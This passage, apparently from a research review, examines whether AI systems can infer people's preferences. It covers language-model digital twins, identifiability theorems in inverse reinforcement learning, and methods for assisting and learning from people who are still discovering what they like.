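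Wang and colleagues calculated these correlations for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, each of which compared two groups of participants. They measured the correlation within each group, so that predicting the difference between groups would not raise it. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. At the size of the original studies, the twins could not make up a 10% shortfall in any experiment. When the researchers simulated much smaller studies, the twins sometimes succeeded, but never in more than 18% of attempts.

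One experiment tested whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people), but the correlation within groups was 0.003. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each group would have left the average effect unchanged and lost almost no information about individuals.

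These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. Wang and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other. A person's party is directly relevant to such questions, so the answers should be easier to predict. The best model's average correlation was 0.22. Under favourable assumptions, the twins reduced the variance by at most 6.9%, too little to replace a tenth of the participants.

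### When people adapt to new conditions

Even accurate predictions may hold only under the conditions in which researchers collected the data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection, now called the Lucas critique, to the models that governments used to choose economic policies. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears. A relation estimated under one policy can fail under another because people change their decisions when their expectations change.

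The same thing can happen with one shopper. Suppose a shop sells coffee at half price one week in four. A customer who drinks a packet a week buys four packets in every sale week and none in between. A model trained on her receipts could predict all her purchases. If the shop makes the discount permanent, the model will predict four packets every week, but she will buy only one, because she no longer needs to stock up.

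Her taste for coffee never changed, so the model's failure is not evidence of a new preference. Its earlier success also didn't show that it had identified her preference, which was for one packet a week. Economists who accepted Lucas's argument tried to build models on things that policy would not alter, such as people's underlying tastes. That solution works only if the new conditions don't change people's tastes as well, which is the kind of stability that Stigler and Becker assumed.

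The critique matters less for small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites Leeper, Sims and Zha, who argued that people may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy. Until they do, the old estimates remain useful. If the coffee shop held one sale a day early, the customer would probably still buy four packets. Similarly, a twin should be more reliable for a slightly reworded survey than for a new service that people will use for years. People may also adapt to the system that is learning from them. In Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum games, players rejected unfair offers more often to train an AI.

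### Answers, reactions and lasting traits

The best-supported finding is that twins can predict some answers to ordinary survey questions, particularly when they have information on related subjects. Predicting reactions to new situations is harder. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins strongly tended to keep a preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The researchers suspect that the published result was in the model's training data, in which case the twins succeeded in the classic experiment by reproducing that result rather than by modelling the person.

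Park and colleagues also tested their twins on five social science experiments. The effects among twins that used both interviews and surveys correlated strongly with those among real participants (0.92), but were typically 4.9 times as large. Such twins might help a researcher choose which experiment to run, but if she relied on their effect sizes to decide how many people to recruit, she would recruit far too few.

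Zhang and Ma built twins of people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date or what was happening at the time. Adding this information changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. The models may have failed to predict how events would affect each person, or the events may have had little effect on people's answers. A more direct test would be whether twins can predict which people change their answers from one survey to the next.

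Showing that a trait lasts is harder still. In the revised study, the best twins' personality scores correlated at 0.86 with the participants' own, but a retest after two weeks cannot show which traits will last for years. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes this point about Park and colleagues' original results, describing them as evidence about recorded answers and not about people over time.

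Twins may also get similar scores to people for different reasons, which is a problem of construct validity. Zhang and Ma checked whether twins' answers to personality questions were related to each other in the same way as people's. The same five broad traits often appeared in the twins' answers, but for more than half the questions, the strength of the link between question and trait differed significantly between twins and people.

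A twin could even predict a preference that did not exist until someone asked about it. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, a twin given the first price a person named, which was partly arbitrary, could have predicted that person's later prices well.

Researchers could test whether a twin has captured something lasting by leaving it unchanged and comparing its predictions with the person's answers over several years. A rising error rate would be a sign of change, as it was in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study. Researchers would still have to find out whether the person's preferences had changed or only their circumstances, as with the coffee buyer.

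## If preferences never changed, could behaviour reveal them?

Suppose a person's preferences never change, and a researcher has a perfect digital twin of her that predicts what she would do in every possible situation. The researcher would learn nothing more by watching her, but may still not know what she wants. Preferences are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one answer. Whether this person's preferences are identifiable from her behaviour depends on how much the researcher already knows about how she makes mistakes.

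### When the observer knows how she makes mistakes

In the most favourable case, she is Boltzmann-rational and the researcher knows it. Even then, her choices cannot distinguish large rewards from a high β. This does not matter to an assistant that serves only her, because doubling every reward and halving β does not change how her options rank. But an assistant dividing its time between two people would need other evidence, such as response times, to tell which of them cared more.

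When actions have later consequences, reward shaping creates another ambiguity. It moves reward between earlier and later steps. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for the kind that leaves behaviour unchanged:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step it is delayed. The function Φ can assign any number to each state.

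Suppose a woman can walk straight to her office or go by way of a café, and her discount factor is 0.9. Giving the café a Φ of 20, and the other places 0, turns reward function A into reward function B:

| Step | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 1 | 1 |
| Home to café | 0 | 18 |
| Café to office | 1 | −19 |

Under A, the café route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under B, it is worth 18 − 0.9 × 19, which is also 0.9. She is indifferent to the café under A, while under B she loves arriving there and hates leaving. She will choose the direct route equally often in both cases, so nobody could tell which description was right by watching her walk to work.

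Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when β is known, only one other kind of change leaves Boltzmann-rational behaviour the same. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average constant. For example, suppose a bookshop sells mystery parcels, half containing a novel and half a cookbook. A customer who gets 2 points from a novel and 0 from a cookbook will buy parcels exactly as often as one with the reverse scores, because both expect 1 point from each parcel.

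Neither ambiguity matters while the customer's situation stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that, in this case, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so an assistant could use any of them to decide when to buy a parcel. This guarantee assumes that she already knows what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that someone who is still finding out may reveal only her preferred action in each state.

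If the shop starts letting customers pick their own book, one reward function recommends the novel and the other the cookbook. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward function will transfer to a setting where the odds of each action's outcomes or the discount factor are different, however small the difference. Whatever the person's true reward function, some of the functions that fit her behaviour rank policies in nearly opposite orders in the new setting. This is a problem because engineers often infer a reward function, instead of copying what a person does, so that a system can cope with new situations.

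### When the observer does not know how she makes mistakes

Real people are not exactly Boltzmann-rational, and nobody has a complete account of their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without one. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and lapses. If p is her planner, R her reward function and π her policy, then

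p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π perfectly and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose a woman makes tea every morning although she has coffee in the cupboard. She may prefer tea and choose what she prefers. She may prefer coffee but always choose the option she likes less. This second explanation replaces R with −R and a rational planner with an anti-rational one, and the two changes cancel, so it predicts the same behaviour. Or she may make tea out of a habit so strong that her preferences have no effect on it. Observing her in more situations would not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit everything she would ever do.

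An assistant meant to please her should bring tea if she chooses well and coffee if she chooses badly, but it doesn't know which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever an assistant does, under some reward function it falls short by at least half of the greatest possible loss.

#### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the scientific principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, fails here, although most people would use it to conclude that the woman likes tea. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function.

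Such a program also specifies the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

- Her planner always produces π, and her reward function is zero everywhere.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and she gets 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
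- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and she loses 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does.

Each of these needs only a few lines of code beyond the description of π. A sensible explanation needs more, because it has to include how biased she is. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant digits changed what students would pay for wine and chocolates. A full explanation of a student's offers would have to include how far each one was from what she really wanted to pay. Her policy does not contain that information, since two people who know exactly what she would do can still disagree about which of her choices are mistakes.

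Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, provided that the programming language is reasonable, a condition they cannot define exactly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. Even if that conjecture is wrong, simplicity is a poor guide to what a person wants, because any sensible explanation has a counterpart of almost the same length in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it.

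Their poker example shows how one action can fit opposite aims without any such perversity. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may be trusting the odds and trying to win the money, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens and be trying to flatter him by letting him win.

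In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would be relying on assumptions we already hold about people. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. For example, we might assume that a person who snatches her hand away from a hot stove does not want to be burned. We cannot get these assumptions from observations alone, because the same observations fit any reward function.

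### When the observer is almost right

Researchers make assumptions about how people choose, and those assumptions are always somewhat wrong. In their papers, Skalse and Abate study which errors matter. The table gives their results for an observer who uses the Boltzmann model, except in the third row, where the observer assumes that the person never makes mistakes.

| What the observer gets wrong | What the inferred reward function is still sure to get right |
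|---|---|
| How reliably she chooses (β) | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of her mistakes, if she tries every action sometimes and the best one most often in every state | Which policies are best |
| Whether she makes mistakes at all | Neither |
| Her discount factor | Neither |
| The odds that an action leads to a particular outcome | Neither |

The second row supports using the Boltzmann model, since people's real mistakes may not follow its formula. But that result does not cover people who regularly do the wrong thing by their own standards. If a smoker wants to stop but lights up nine times out of ten, the model will assign a higher value to smoking than to not smoking.

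#### A small error in the discount factor

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor may not lead to a nearly correct reward function. They had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale called STARC. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

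Their theorem concerns behavioural models, which are rules for turning a reward function into a policy:

*Let f_γ be a behavioural model whose predictions do not change under reward shaping with discount factor γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where at least one choice of action affects what happens next, and for any discount factor γ₃ used in measuring the STARC distance.*

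The observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁, while the person's real discount factor is γ₂. ε-robustness would guarantee that any reward function the observer infers is within ε of the true one. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee better than 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor. Two reward functions chosen at random are roughly that far apart. The theorem applies to both the Boltzmann model and the assumption that people never make mistakes.

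In the walk to work, for example, suppose reward function A is the true one and the woman's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One function that fits her behaviour gives −16.9 for walking to the café and 20 for going on to the office. At 0.89, the café route is worth −16.9 + 17.8, or 0.9, which is the value her choices imply. At her real discount factor, it is worth −16.9 + 18, or 1.1, which is more than the 1 point for walking straight to work. An assistant that used this function with the correct discount factor would send her to the café, although she would rather go straight to the office.

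Observers are likely to make errors of this size. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and behavioural research suggests that people do not discount at a constant rate.

However, the theorem shows only what could go wrong, which may not be what usually happens. A sensible algorithm would probably choose rewards closer to zero than 20 and −16.9, and those would do little harm in this example. Skalse and Abate reply that any rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit will be badly wrong for some possible person. Choosing small rewards works if people's real rewards are also small and smooth, but that is another assumption about people, and the rule would fail for a woman who loved the café and dreaded leaving it.

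Skalse and Abate also describe a restriction that removes the problem, though few human activities are simple enough to meet it. If the observer knows that only one transition between states carries any reward, an error in the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Some tasks do not require the whole reward function. A system that only imitates a person does not need to know whether she likes tea or wants coffee but is bad at getting it, since it should make tea in both cases. A system that plans for her in a familiar setting can ignore ambiguity about scaling, shaping and the averaging of outcomes, provided that it has the right model of her mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares the ambiguity that each kind of data leaves with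 the ambiguity that each task can tolerate. Similarly, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that preserves how a player responds to others, rather than the player's exact reward function. None of this helps an assistant decide whether to correct someone's choices, because R and −R then require opposite actions.

More varied evidence can remove some of the ambiguities. Suppose the bookshop also sold parcels with a 70% chance of a novel and a 30% chance of a cookbook. A customer who valued novels at 2 points and cookbooks at 0 would expect 1.4 points from a parcel, while one with the opposite values would expect only 0.6, so their purchases would now differ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more generally that sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer even when they do not identify the full reward function.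 Prior knowledge can also help. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if rewards depend only on the state a person is in, her behaviour in some environments identifies them up to a constant.

The researcher could also detect reward shaping by asking the woman to compare the walk to the café with the walk to the office, ignoring what comes afterwards. She should choose the office under A and the café under B. But people may not ignore what comes afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants leaned towards judging routes by regret, which shaping does not affect. If she judges the walks that way, her answer will be the same under A and B.

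Sometimes behaviour doesn't reveal a preference because the person was not paying attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that requests extra demonstrations focused on particular features of a task. It fits one reward function to all the demonstrations, but assumes that the person took more care over the features it had asked about. The robot can then distinguish a person who doesn't care about a feature from one who didn't notice it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) gives another reason to do more than watch, which is that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled environment.

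However, answers and demonstrations are behaviour too, so interpreting them also requires a model of how people make mistakes. A tea drinker who always did the opposite of what she wanted might also say the opposite of what she meant. Researchers need assumptions from outside the data to rule her out, and shared human psychology is the obvious source. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, which requires shared assumptions. These assumptions easily rule out the tea drinker.

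They are less helpful with ordinary mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A developer who relies on common sense to identify mistakes therefore has to choose whose common sense to use.

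Researchers can also start by assuming that people are roughly rational and let the data correct the details. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an early attempt at this promising, although Skalse and Abate say that learning people's biases from data has run into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which inaccurate models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced them. A better model of human psychology can therefore improve the results even where the theorems rule out a guarantee.

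## What can be inferred from people who are still learning what they like?

People often find out what they like by trying things. A newcomer to a city, for example, eats at several restaurants before settling on a favourite. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, point out that the people who supply training data are often learning too. Someone demonstrating a task for a robot may get better at it, and someone labelling images may misunderstand the instructions until she has seen more examples. Even if their preferences are fixed, their early choices are poor evidence of them.

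An observer who treats a learner's early choices as random mistakes can badly misjudge what she likes. But if the observer knows how she learns, they can sometimes infer more from her than from an expert, because her reaction to each experience is also evidence.

### When one bad experience settles the matter

Suppose a woman's usual café gives her a lunch worth 0.5 every day. A new restaurant serves lunches worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the others, so its lunches are worth 0.7 on average, but she doesn't know this. She is a greedy chooser, meaning she always goes wherever her lunches have been best on average so far. The first time she tries the restaurant, there is a 30% chance that her lunch is worth 0. If it is, her average for the restaurant is 0 and she never goes back. From then on, she gets 0.2 less per day than she would get on average at the restaurant.

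She will also leave for good if bad lunches outnumber good ones at any later point. Counting both cases, the chance that she eventually gives up the better restaurant is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

A careless person who knows that the restaurant is better may go to the café by accident one day in ten, but one slip does not make another more likely, and over time her choices clearly show that she prefers the restaurant. The greedy chooser's mistake, by contrast, depends on what happened to her, and it keeps her from the experience that would correct it. After 100 days, she may have eaten at the café 99 times. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would then put the café 4.6 points ahead, and its lead would grow every day, although the restaurant is better by 0.2.

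Chan and colleagues study people who are still learning what they like, using a model called the assistive multi-armed bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, a person repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards she does not know. In the assistive version, she asks for an option in each round, a robot decides which option she gets, and she finds out how good it was. The robot sees her requests but not her rewards. It tries to keep her regret low, meaning the total by which her rewards fall short of what the best option would have given her.

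An assistant could order her lunch from whichever place she has requested most often, breaking ties in favor of her latest request. This rule works well for the careless person. But if the greedy chooser's first restaurant lunch is bad, she asks for the café on the next two days, which puts the café ahead. The assistant then makes her loss harder to escape. If she became curious about the restaurant after 99 requests for the café, she would have to ask for it on 98 days before the assistant ordered from it.

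Chan and colleagues generalise the example in their Proposition 4. They prove that in some bandit problems, a greedy learner and a robot that follows her most frequent request may never settle on the best option. The proof uses one option of known value and one of unknown value, as in the lunch example. Once the learner and the robot both pick the known option in the same round, they pick it forever, and there is a positive chance that this happens when the other option is better.

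A robot can avoid this trap by experimenting on her behalf. It can try every option repeatedly, at longer and longer intervals, and follow her most frequent request the rest of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far. If the robot made sure that she had 20 lunches at the restaurant, the chance that they would average less than 0.5 would be under 2%. The drawback is that she sometimes gets a lunch she did not ask for.

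### A poor strategy that is easy to assist

Chan and colleagues found that better learners are not always easier to help. Their counterexample is a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, which applies when each option either succeeds or fails. A person who follows it asks for the same option again after a success and a different one after a failure.

Suppose the café's lunches now vary too, and are good 50% of the time, compared with 70% at the restaurant. On her own, she leaves the restaurant after 30% of her visits and the café after 50%. In the long run, she eats at the restaurant on 62.5% of days and gets about 7.5 fewer good lunches per 100 days than if she always ate there. She never improves because she considers only her last meal.

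An assistant that knows her strategy can work out from each request how the last meal went. If she ate at the restaurant yesterday and asks for it again, the lunch was good. If she asks for the café instead, it was bad. The assistant can therefore keep a record of her rewards, which she doesn't do herself, and use it as well as if it had seen the rewards directly. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the best possible strategy for an ordinary bandit problem. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. The researchers attribute the gap to imperfect training of the assistant.

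A greedy chooser's requests reveal less. After a bad lunch she may well ask for the same place, because her average experience there is still better. Across a range of simulated strategies, regret with assistance was lower when a person's first five requests gave more information about which option was best (correlation −0.82).

The robot also needs a suitable model of how she learns. Chan and colleagues trained robots to help one kind of person and then paired them with other kinds. The table shows how much the robot changed the person's total reward over 50 rounds.

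| How the person really chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes a mostly greedy learner | Robot assumes she already knows the best option but sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy, with some random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
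| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |

Robots that ignored the fact that people were still learning left three of these four learners worse off than no help would have. The robot trained on mostly greedy learners helped all four, so a rough model of how people learn may sometimes be enough. But the robot trained on win-stay-lose-shift learners reduced the mostly greedy learner's reward by 0.60, and another learner, who already used a nearly optimal strategy, lost reward with every robot.

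### Simulating a learner for each possible preference

Chan and colleagues' robot has to act while the person is learning. Giles and Chan study an observer who only watches, but who can see the result of each action. The observer does not know how much the person liked that result, and has to infer her reward function. Their method works as follows:

1. List the possible reward functions and give each a starting probability. Create a simulated learner for each one.
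2. Watch the person attempt the task. Calculate how likely each simulated learner was to act as she did, and raise the probabilities of the reward functions whose learners predicted her well.
3. Score the result of her attempt under each reward function, and let each simulated learner learn from its own score.
4. Repeat for her next attempt.

The third step separates this method from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Giles and Chan illustrate it with a choice between two actions, which can be pictured as buttons on a vending machine. Button A usually produces an apple and button B a banana, but with probability ε the machine produces the other fruit. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

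If she knows how the machine works and ε is small, her first press is good evidence. If ε is 0.5, both buttons produce each fruit half the time, so she has no reason to favour either button and the observer will learn nothing however long she keeps pressing.

A beginner's first press reveals nothing about her preferences because she doesn't know what the buttons do, but her second press can. Say she presses A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she might rate A one point above B, and at β = 1 she would press it again 73% of the time. If she dislikes them, she might rate A one point below B and press it again only 27% of the time. An observer who started with even odds and sees her press A again should think it 73% likely that she likes apples. This reasoning works equally well at any value of ε, even 0.5, where she is wrong to think that the button made a difference.

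Giles and Chan then tested the method on a five-by-five grid. A simulated person tries to reach one of two prize squares without falling into a hole, and sometimes slips sideways. Each prize is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4, which makes 25 possible reward functions. Before seeing anything, the observer gives the true function a probability of 4%.

An observer who wrongly assumed that a learner's policy was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts by the learner. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced person as a learner, was about as harmful. The observer who ignored learning did worst on the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan think this supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record their demonstrations.

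An observer with a roughly correct model of learning did much better. The simulated learners were placed on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how they judged a move. At one end, they relied on what they already expected to follow it, and at the other, on what actually followed it in that attempt. When the learner was at 0.5 and the observer assumed any value from 0 to 0.8, the observer finally assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Only the most inaccurate assumptions did as badly as ignoring learning. A probability of 20% is five times the starting figure but still leaves most of the probability on wrong reward functions.

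### Why a beginner can reveal more than an expert

When the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*).

One advantage of watching beginners is that they get into situations that experts avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit. She will sometimes end up in dangerous positions, and an observer can see which ones she then tries to avoid. An expert may never get into those positions, so an observer can't learn what to do there from the expert's driving.

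When a learner gives up on an option also indicates how much worse it is than the best one. Guo and colleagues consider someone who tries all her options equally often and drops one as soon as it is clearly worse than the best. The smaller the difference, the more tries she needs to detect it. For this strategy, the estimated difference is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of tries before she drops the option. An option dropped after 100 tries is therefore about twice as far behind the best as one dropped after 400. Someone who already knew the best option would never try the others, so an observer could not tell how much worse they were.

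Guo and colleagues prove that the observer's error also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, nearly as fast as if the observer had seen the rewards. A person who learns quickly is harder to learn from, because she spends little time on bad options and so leaves little evidence about them. The method also requires that her decision to drop an option depend on how bad it is. If she tried everything at random for a month and then committed to her favourite, the observer would learn which option she thought best but not how large the differences between the options were.

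Learners can even reveal differences in preference that no amount of expert behaviour could. One example is the woman who can walk straight to her office or go by way of a café. Once she knows both routes, she behaves the same way whether she is indifferent to the café or loves arriving there (18 points) and hates leaving (−19). If she is new to the city, though, she might judge each step by what it gives her plus whatever she already expects to come next. She expects nothing to follow the café on her first visit, so she rates the walk there at 0 if she is indifferent to it and at 18 if she loves arriving. If she rates it at 18, she will probably go back the next day. Her rating falls to 0.9, the value of the café route under both descriptions, only as she learns how much she hates leaving. Somebody could therefore tell which description was right by watching her first week, but not by starting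 a year later.

Giles and Chan simulated a more complicated case, with four reward functions that differ only by this kind of reward shaping. Watching an expert left the observer no better informed about which function was the true one. When the observer watched a fairly reliable learner (β = 5), the probability it assigned to the true function approached 100% within 500 attempts.

### Doing better than the person observed

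An observer who infers a learner's goal may be able to outperform the learner. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob watching his friend Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Nobody can explain the rules to Bob because he doesn't speak Japanese. If he can infer the aim of the game from how Alice's play improves, he may end up playing better than she does.

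Their method assumes that the learner improves in a particular way. She works out how good each action would be if she behaved as usual afterwards, and then chooses between actions by the Boltzmann formula. Let π₁ be her policy before an improvement and π₂ her policy after it. With the report's usual symbols, the reward for taking action a in state s is then

r(s, a) = (1/β) · [log π₂(a|s) + γ · E(D(s′))]

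The first term applies the Boltzmann formula in reverse, so that actions she chooses more often get higher rewards. In the second, D(s′) measures how much her choices in the next state s′ differ between the two policies, and E is the average over the states that might come next. This term corrects for her having judged the action by her old habits. Jacq and colleagues prove that the reward function this formula gives differs from the true one only by reward shaping, so both have the same best policy.

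The first test used a small grid, where the observer knew both policies exactly. The learner scored 0.72 after one improvement. An agent trained on the inferred reward function scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 moves after each improvement and always assumed the same learning method, whether or not the learner used it.

| How the learner really improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
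|---|---|---|
| By the method the observer assumed | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| By soft value iteration, a related method | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| By Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| By random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer scored higher in three cases. Jacq and colleagues treat the Q-learning result as a tie, which is reasonable given how much the scores varied between runs.

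The researchers also tried four simulated robots. On a scale where the learner's first observed performance was 0 and its last was 1, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 with three of the robots and −0.99 with the fourth, a one-legged hopper. The hopper fell over a lot early in its training, and the researchers suspect that the observer mistook falling for something the learner wanted. The three successes do not show that the inferred rewards were exact, because the observer kept practising after the learner's last observed attempt and could have overtaken the learner with a reward function that was only roughly right.

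Ramponi and colleagues object that people do not improve steadily, because they make mistakes and have setbacks. Their method instead assumes that a learner keeps adjusting her behaviour in whatever direction increases her expected reward fastest. They say this method is less sensitive to setbacks, but it still depends on an assumption about how people learn.

### What an observer can guarantee

Nobody knows exactly how a given person learns, so guarantees that hold for many kinds of learners would help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) looks for such guarantees for two broad types of learner.

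A no-regret learner may use any strategy as long as her average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If her total regret after T rounds is at most √T, for example, her average regret is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards. Those estimates approach the truth, so although she never stops making mistakes, her mistakes come to reflect her true preferences.

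In the table, "possible" means that some method's average error shrinks to zero, and "impossible" means that for every method there is a learner for whom its average error does not shrink to zero.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is best | Possible | Unproven |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person with her preferences would choose each action | Impossible | Unproven |
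| How large each reward is | Impossible | Possible |

An observer can find the best action by copying whatever a no-regret learner did last. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner's regret after T rounds is at most f(T). In the first round, the observer has nothing to copy, so it picks at random and loses at most 1. In every later round, it loses what the learner lost in the round before, so its total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If the learner loses no more than 20 points in 1,000 rounds, the observer loses no more than 21. When the task involves several different situations, the observer copies the learner's last action in each one, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

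This guarantee depends on how well the person learns. The greedy chooser who has given up on the restaurant loses 0.2 a day forever, so she is not a no-regret learner, and an assistant that copied her last request would lose just as much.

Whether to copy a person's last choice or her most frequent one depends on why she makes mistakes. If she picks the worse option for 200 days while she is learning and the better one from then on, copying her last choice corrects the error within a day, while copying her most frequent choice takes until day 400. If she knows the better option but picks the worse one at random one day in ten, copying her last choice repeats every mistake, while copying her most frequent choice soon avoids them.

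The sizes of the rewards are harder to learn because a no-regret learner may never try the alternatives. Suppose she orders noodles on the first day and every day afterwards. She may love noodles and hate everything else on the menu, or she may like every dish equally. In both cases she behaves the same way and has no regret. Any guess the observer makes about the other dishes will be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases, and watching for longer does not help.

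This does not contradict Guo and colleagues, who could estimate the sizes because they knew the learner's rule for dropping an option. A no-regret guarantee limits only her total loss.

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying every option, so an observer who knows β can estimate the rewards from how often she chooses each one. Suppose A is one point better than B and β = 1. She chooses between them at random for 100 rounds, and then chooses A 73% of the time. Pooling all her choices gives an estimated difference of about 0.89 after 1,000 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000, because the later choices increasingly outnumber the random ones.

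An observer who knows the size of every reward also knows which action is best, so for a single repeated choice, the result about sizes implies weaker versions of the other two. But its error bound applies only after the person has tried every option, and it becomes loose when she rarely chooses some of them. The researchers conjecture that stronger guarantees exist, but these remain unproven.

Economists have used the no-regret assumption to study auctions. Estimates of what bidders think an item is worth usually assume that every bidder is already responding as well as possible to the others. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that they are learning. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies this approach to bidders in an experiment. For each bidder, it considers every whole-number value from 1 to 60 and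 picks the one that would give her the least regret about the bids she made. Sizes are easier to infer here than in the noodle example because an economist who knows the auction's rules can calculate what other bids would have won and cost, which leaves only one unknown number for each bidder.

### Beliefs and true preferences

All these methods treat what a learner eventually does as evidence of her true rewards. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover only what she currently believes. After one bad lunch, the greedy chooser believes that the restaurant is worth 0. Her choices follow from that belief, so we can't infer from them that the restaurant is really worth 0.7 to her. An assistant that knew her belief and how little experience it rested on would have a reason to suggest a second visit.

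Petriconi and colleagues study learners who choose partly at random, picking an option more often when they think it more likely to be the best. An observer can calculate how far apart a learner thinks the options are from the probability of each choice. But this works only while she is still dividing her choices between them. Once she has nearly settled on a favourite, small errors in the probability of her picking something else cause large errors in the estimated difference. The Boltzmann formula illustrates this, although the study uses a different one. At β = 1, mistaking a probability of 50% for 51% changes the estimated difference by 0.04 points, while mistaking 0.1% for 1.1% changes it by 2.4 points.

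The observer also has to estimate those probabilities, although each choice shows only what she picked. In one set of simulations, the learners kept the same probabilities for 500 to 2,000 choices before updating their beliefs, so the observer could estimate the probabilities by counting choices. Few people would make that many choices before reconsidering. Petriconi and colleagues suggest using the fact that beliefs change gradually to reduce the number of observations needed.

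### Simulated people with fixed rewards

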